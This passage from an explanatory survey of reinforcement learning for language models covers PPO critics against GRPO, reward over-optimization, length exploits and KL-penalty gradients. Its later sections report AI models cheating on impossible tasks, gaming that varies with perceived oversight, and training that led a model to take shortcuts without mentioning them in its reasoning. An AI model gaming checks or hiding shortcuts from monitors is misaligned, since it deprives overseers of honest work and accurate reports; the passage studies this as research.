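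Training on single attempts nonetheless required a critic. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, the model scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below its starting point. Updating the critic once per batch instead of twice lowered scores by 2.3 points on AIME and 5.0 on BeyondAIME. Unfreezing its attention layers lowered the AIME score by 6.7 points but barely changed the BeyondAIME score. VAPO without the new clipping collapsed after about 90 steps, so a well-trained critic doesn't make up for stale data.

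Computing advantages for individual tokens worked better than treating a whole turn as one action, even though a turn would seem the natural unit for an agent. After 400 steps, the token-level version scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, and the better of two turn-level versions scored 87.3%.

SAO also suits situations that offer only one attempt, such as a live user's request. In a simulation where the rewarded writing style changed twice during training, a policy with a critic adapted quickly. A policy whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards adapted more slowly, because rewards from the old style still dominated the average. All these experiments used the same 30-billion-parameter model, and Hou and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for smaller models or shorter tasks.

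### PPO against GRPO at different batch sizes

SAO and GRPO were compared at only one batch size, 128 attempts per update, while VAPO used 512. Wei and colleagues suspected that batch size determines the outcome of such comparisons. A critic's main purpose is to reduce noise. A large batch also averages out noise, but it can't remove errors that the critic introduces.

They carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. GRPO and PPO used the same policy objective, with clipping similar to SAO's, and the same number of completions per update, but GRPO drew up to 16 completions per prompt while PPO drew one. They also varied $\alpha$ in VAPO's formula for PPO. At $\alpha=0.1$ the final reward has almost no direct influence on the update for the first token, which depends on the critic instead. At $\alpha=1.5$ the final reward keeps about half its weight there.

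The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on single-turn problems, with three runs per setting. The terminal runs trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks by typing commands, with up to 64 turns and one run per setting. The table gives average test scores:

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
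| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes. In the terminal tasks, PPO's lead reached 5.9 points. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO caught up and overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic.

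In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update scored slightly higher than GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. These estimates leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal tasks. For a team that trains only once, including it would bring PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. The estimates also leave out the resources needed to run the agents' sandboxes. These rise with the number of attempts, so the estimates understate what large batches require.

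**Bias and variance.** Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how closely an update points in the direction of the true policy gradient. They describe each method with two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient, so it is 1 when the two point the same way. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much single completions scatter around that average. For a batch of $B$ completions, the expected cosine is roughly

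$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Suppose that PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000:

| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The two are equal at a batch size of about 2,170. Beyond that, the critic's errors limit PPO, whose cosine cannot exceed 0.8 at any batch size. Relying less on the critic raises that limit, which is consistent with the results for $\alpha=0.5$ and 1.5.

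By the same account, critics should help more on longer tasks, because when a single reward at the end applies to every action, each further action adds noise to the gradient. Wei and colleagues measured this on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure called HalfCheetah run. When they lengthened HalfCheetah's episodes from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032. On the pendulum, the batch size at which GRPO overtook PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ rose from 4 for 5 actions to 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200. On the longest HalfCheetah episodes, PPO with a larger $\alpha$ was still ahead of GRPO at the largest batch size tested.

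The formula closely predicted the measured cosines, but it was fully tested only on the control tasks. The evidence for language models is that their training results follow the same pattern. The mathematics and terminal tasks also differ in many ways besides length, and because each setting had only one training run, the terminal results could partly reflect chance.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubled GRPO's batch size without changing the learning rate and needed 67% more samples to reach the same score. Raising the rate with the square root of the batch size avoided most of this loss over a wide range of batch sizes. Wei and colleagues used the same policy learning rate for language models at every batch size. PPO and GRPO therefore have the same batch size and learning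 rate within each row of the table, but the figures of 91 and 342 GPU-hours come from different batch sizes, and a higher rate might have let GRPO reach its score sooner.

GRPO remains the simpler choice for a team that can generate rollouts quickly and has room for batches of thousands. A critic becomes worth training when agents take an hour per attempt, because batches that large are then rarely practical.

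### More reliable critics

The size of PPO's advantage also depends on how good its critic is, and two papers from August 2026 suggest that standard recipes still left room for improvement.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) looked for faults by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly perfect reward on these problems, so a failure points to the optimization. Ordinary PPO improved and then collapsed.

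Replacing PPO's clip with one that limits the absolute change in a token's probability made training stable at $\lambda=1$. Training failed again at $\lambda=0.99$ because the policy now relied on the critic's predictions, some of which fell outside the range from 0 to 1 even though the reward was always 0 or 1. Qi and colleagues added a function that keeps the critic's output within that range. They also trained the critic on the final reward alone, as VC-PPO does.

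Teams often monitor a critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the target that the critic's predictions account for. If the target includes the critic's own earlier predictions, explained variance can approach 1 even while training is unstable. The measure is informative only when the target is the actual reward.

Qi and colleagues also stopped normalizing the advantages in each batch, contrary to older advice, and got better results on held-out problems. Many PPO implementations normalize advantages, and in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments this prevented a large loss of accuracy. But as a policy approaches perfect scores, its advantages should shrink toward zero. If the remaining advantages are mostly noise of about ±0.01, dividing by their standard deviation scales them up to about ±1. Qi and colleagues' rewards had a known range, though. Normalization may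 still be useful with a learned reward model, whose scale is arbitrary.

On about 40,000 problems, the complete recipe outperformed both an earlier critic recipe and Dr. GRPO with 16 completions per prompt. Wei and colleagues normalized advantages in their PPO runs, so those results may understate how well a critic can perform at large batch sizes.

**Information hidden from the policy.** A critic is only needed during training, so it can be given information that would spoil the task for the policy, such as the correct answer. In the earlier wrong answer, "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 48, so 108", a critic given the correct answer of 102 can more easily predict, once "48" appears, that the final answer will be wrong.

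Giving the critic extra information doesn't bias the policy gradient as long as that information doesn't depend on the token being judged, a condition any baseline has to meet. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, point out that a reference answer meets this condition, as do other completions to the same prompt and their rewards. The result of running the completion's code doesn't, because it depends on the tokens the policy chose.

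A 4-billion-parameter model was trained in four settings. In three, the informed critic received the correct answer or the solved puzzle, and in the fourth it received three other completions and their rewards. Training with the informed critic gave the highest training reward in all four settings. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn. To judge a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself, while an informed critic can compare the grid with the solution.

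Wei and colleagues found almost no such benefit in mathematics. At the last token, their informed critic explained 97% of the variation in reward, versus 53% for an ordinary one, but near the start of a completion the two were nearly identical. Validation accuracy with the two critics never differed by more than 0.9 points. The extra information therefore seems most useful when many decisions follow one another and the solution shows whether each was right. In Qi and colleagues' small test, a critic with access to the answers sped up learning, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then declined.

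A team can use both a group and a critic. Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, whose baseline is a weighted average of the group's mean reward and the critic's prediction. The weight shifts toward the critic as its predictions improve, so a poor critic does less damage.

### Which PPO knowledge returned

A team that had kept its notes on critics from 2024 would have found some of them useful again and others misleading:

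| Question | Usual PPO practice by 2024 | Practice in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the critic start? | From the reward model | From training on the starting policy's own completions |
| Which $\lambda$? | One value, often 0.95 | 1 for the critic, and a value that depends on length for the policy |
| How often does the critic learn? | As often as the policy | Twice as often in SAO, equally often in Wei and colleagues' runs |
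| Are advantages normalized? | Often | Disputed |
| What does the critic read? | The same text as the policy | Sometimes also the answer, the tests or other completions |

Critic pretraining is the clearest example of knowledge about critics that teams needed again. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues advised training the critic before the first policy update. This advice matters more now because a badly initialized critic can do more harm to the policy when completions are long. The amount of pretraining needed still depends on the task. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from a critic warm-up on their 1,460 problems but used 15 warm-up steps in larger runs.

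The meaning of $\lambda$ also carried over, but the familiar value of 0.95 no longer suited the critic's own training.

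## Do models still exploit the reward, and is the KL penalty still needed?

A better critic or a more stable loss helps the policy earn more reward, but this is an improvement only while the reward still measures what people want. PPO users relied on the KL penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward was a good measure. Many teams that train with verifiers now omit this penalty.

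### How over-optimization grows with distance

Measuring over-optimization properly takes more human labels than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of completions to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model defines quality in this experiment, its score shows how much of a policy's gain in proxy score is real.

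They used PPO without a KL penalty, and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ completions and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$, while the gold score rises, peaks and falls. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the PPO curve gives:

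| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0 |

Whatever the constants, this curve falls back to zero gain at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had a lower $b$ under PPO, with $a$ unchanged, so the gold score peaked at a higher value and a larger divergence. In the example, lowering $b$ to 0.35 doubles the divergence at the peak to 41 and raises the peak to 2.24. More preference data also helped, though the proxies were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

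Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, and the gold score would never decline. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have another form. One likely cause is that the proxy becomes systematically wrong on text unlike its training data.

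How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average reward can rise by at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

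where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further than $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. If $pM$ is 1,000, the useful limit is 6.9. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it only to 9.2, and the largest possible gain by 15%.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimized with best-of-$n$ and a similar reweighting of samples. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed a far larger divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so these limits don't carry over directly to PPO. The finding that the benefit of more data grows slowly, at a logarithmic rate, is more useful.

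### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss stops pushing two responses apart once their margin reaches 1, and tried seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

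With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small $\beta$, which allows more movement, often peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The smallest model drifted furthest and got worse almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower, and at 6.9 billion parameters it hardly over-optimized. This result is better evidence for IPO than the bandit problem used to motivate it.

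Gao and colleagues' PPO curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as their curve, so the results confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't confirm the exact formula.

The cause is that the preference pairs don't determine the probabilities of responses outside them. In the earlier multiplication example, a policy that almost always answered "96" had the same DPO loss as a sensible one, because "96" appeared in no pair. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reproduced this drift with a small network and a single preference between two sequences. All three losses moved probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

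DPO's training statistics are poor indicators of over-optimization. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was almost unrelated to win rate. The probability of the chosen completions measures the policy's distance from the reference model more reliably than it measures loss of quality. The reference model has usually been fine-tuned on those completions, so their average log-ratio is roughly the negative of a KL divergence and has to fall as the policy moves away. Win rates improved during the first part of this fall and declined later.

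### Length as a recurring exploit

Longer answers are the best-documented way to raise a learned reward. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. To separate length from other improvements, they compared the rewards of answers within 20-token ranges of length, before and after PPO. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models acting as annotators then compared each trained model's answers with those of the supervised starting model:

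| | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after ordinary PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, length-only reward and no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |

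On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The length-only results are harder to interpret because the annotator models may prefer long answers. But that preference can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model had a win rate of 48% with an average of 141 tokens, while the length-only policy won 56% with 118 tokens.

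The last row suggests that the KL penalty contributed to this success. A length reward does not measure quality, so only the penalty discourages repetitive filler. It makes the policy reach the target length with text that is fairly probable under the starting model.

Tripling the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the resulting model won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. No change to the PPO stage worked on every dataset. Singhal and colleagues trace the main problem to the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. Balancing the lengths in the preference data removed the correlation, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than chance, so it had apparently learned very little apart from length.

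DPO also learned the length shortcut from its preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in their smallest model than in the larger ones, and more when $\beta$ kept the policy close to the reference model. They suspect that a policy with limited capacity relies on the simplest features. Adding R-DPO's length penalty changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

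The bias toward long answers then returned with GRPO, whose averaging favored long wrong answers, and with model judges, whose rubrics rewarded extra material. A team that removes one cause of long answers still has to check for the others.

### What a verifier can miss

A verifier does not generally reward longer answers, but it also checks something narrower than what people want. Tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, so code can pass them without solving the problem. An agent with access to the checking process may also be able to interfere with it.

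One way to measure such gaming is to assign tasks that have no honest solution, so that apparent success indicates cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 model card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

| Impossible task | Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Warns against cheating | 37.5% | 20.0% |
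| Using a computer's graphical interface | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Warns against cheating | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less, and the warning worked better on it. With Opus 4.6, the warning coincided with more cheating on the computer tasks. The tasks were designed to elicit cheating, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model cheats in ordinary use. They also can't be used to determine how much of the cheating came from training with verifiers.

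According to *why do models task game*, DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success affected whether it gamed a task. A test may therefore understate gaming if the model believes it is closely supervised.

### When training acts on the reasoning

PPO users learned to read samples when a reward looked too good. With reasoning models, they can also read the reasoning, which often mentions a shortcut before the model takes it. This check works less well if training also puts pressure on what the model writes in its reasoning. Google examined this effect when it reported on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon, the subject of Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

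Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the measurements from a training run that put such pressure on the reasoning. During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

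If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

This can happen because the policy gradient changes the probability of every token in a completion, including the reasoning. When a penalty depends on what the reasoning contains, the model can avoid it by leaving out the incriminating words. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, such words appeared at a roughly constant rate. That supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although the original run was small and was not part of any production model.

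### Where the KL penalty went

The safeguard changed its place with each algorithm:

| Method | KL term | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Part of the reward at every token | 0.02 in InstructGPT |
| DPO | Implicit in the loss through $\beta$ | Usually 0.1 in the first experiments |
| GRPO | Separate term in the loss | 0.04 in DeepSeekMath, 0.001 in R1-Zero |
| Many RLVR recipes | None | 0 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are typical of the last group. In *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization*, they omit the KL penalty because they consider its effect on performance minimal, citing two earlier studies.

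There are good reasons to drop the KL penalty when a program checks the final answers. A learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, but a program that compares final answers works equally well however unusual the reasoning is. A policy that has to learn long reasoning may also need to move far from its starting point. Dropping the reference model saves 14 GB of memory at 7 billion parameters and one pass over every completion.

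Even with learned rewards, the penalty may affect quality in much the same way as stopping the run early. When Gao and colleagues varied its coefficient, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence from the initial policy but not the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings. Singhal and colleagues' runs that rewarded only length are a counterexample, since the win rate was higher with the penalty on all three datasets, though by only one point on Stack.

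Teams usually keep the KL penalty to preserve abilities that the current reward doesn't measure, or to stabilize training. Experiments in which the penalty made no difference are also open to doubt, because common implementations don't produce the intended gradient.

### Errors in the penalty's gradient

The KL divergence averages log-ratios over the policy's own completions, so changing the parameters changes both each completion's log-ratio and how often the policy produces that completion. Automatic differentiation of an estimate computed from finished samples captures only the change in the log-ratios.

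Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the gradient that remains. For the plain log-ratio, it is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline term does, so a penalty programmed this way adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. For GRPO's estimate $D$, it is the gradient of a KL divergence with the two models swapped, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$.

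Both penalties pull the policy toward the reference model, but with different strengths. For a single token, they add the following to the advantage, in multiples of $\beta$:

| Token's probability relative to the reference model | Intended penalty | GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | −4.61 | −0.99 |
| 10 times | −2.30 | −0.90 |
| One tenth | +2.30 | +9 |
| One hundredth | +4.61 | +99 |

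GRPO's penalty is therefore weaker than intended against gains in probability and much stronger against large losses.

The swap also changes the optimal policy. The optimum now multiplies a completion's reference probability by $\beta/(\lambda-r)$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, instead of by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the multiplication example at $\beta=0.1$, the intended optimum is right 99.995% of the time, and the swapped one is right 95.2% of the time.

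An accurate estimate of the divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Conversely, half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate, but its gradient is exactly right for a single choice.

Long completions add another error, because a loss that treats every position separately ignores that each token affects which tokens follow it, and therefore their penalties. PPO's original method accounts for this effect because it includes the penalty in the reward, and a token's advantage includes later rewards. Tang and Munos found these mistakes in GRPO's published pseudocode and in the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct. A correct gradient matters most when the divergence is large, as in on-policy distillation.

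Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the consequences by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four versions of the penalty:

| Estimate | Place | Correct on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward, as in PPO | Yes | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | No | Unstable |
| GRPO's $D$ | Reward | No | Collapsed |
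| GRPO's $D$ | Loss, as in GRPO | No | Stable |

PPO's version of the KL penalty also produced better models, both on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training task. GRPO's version is therefore usable but not the best choice, and experiments that compare it with using no penalty don't show what a correct penalty would do.

None of the four is exact when the completions come from an older policy. But Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stabilize asynchronous training on very stale data. A team that dropped the penalty while training on fresh samples may therefore want to restore it after switching to asynchronous training.

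Better estimates of the KL divergence can also reduce noise. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) replaces the sampled token's log-ratio with an average over every possible next token, and derives an unbiased gradient from it.

### Why on-policy training may stay close anyway

Reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) fine-tuned dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, with different settings, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some were trained with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward and no KL term. As GRPO improved on the new task, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities.

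The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved, measured by the KL divergence on the new task's prompts. In a small image-recognition experiment, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. For the language models, it explained 71%.

GRPO trains on the policy's own samples and lowers the probability of wrong answers, while supervised fine-tuning does neither. To test which difference reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues added two methods on the science questions. Training only on the policy's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which lowered the probability of wrong answers from another model, caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. The protection against forgetting therefore comes from on-policy sampling.

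The multiplication example shows why. A policy that keeps only its correct answers, in their existing proportions, gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Its divergence from the starting policy is 0.69, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset containing only B would also lead to a score of 100%, but with a divergence of 2.30.

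According to a theorem in *RL's Razor*, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges, under certain conditions, to the closest policy with a perfect score. The argument treats training as a series of projections onto the nearest suitable distribution, which real gradient steps only approximate. In the first worked example, a single average update shifted the policy toward A, its most probable answer, raising it from 4 to 4.6 times as probable as B.

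On-policy sampling isn't essential if the data come from a suitable source. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier-scale models or online training on outdated samples, so their results don't show whether asynchronous systems have the same protection.

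Staying close to the starting model also doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting the reward. Gao and colleagues trained with PPO on fresh samples, and the true quality of their policies still peaked and then fell. With a flawed verifier, the nearest policy that gets a perfect score may be a dishonest one. Suppose the starting model solves a task honestly in 5% of attempts, passes the tests with a shortcut in 20%, and fails in the rest. The closest policy that always passes takes the shortcut 80% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 1.39, so at $\beta=0.04$ even a correctly programmed KL penalty would be just 0.06, while its average reward rises by 0.75.
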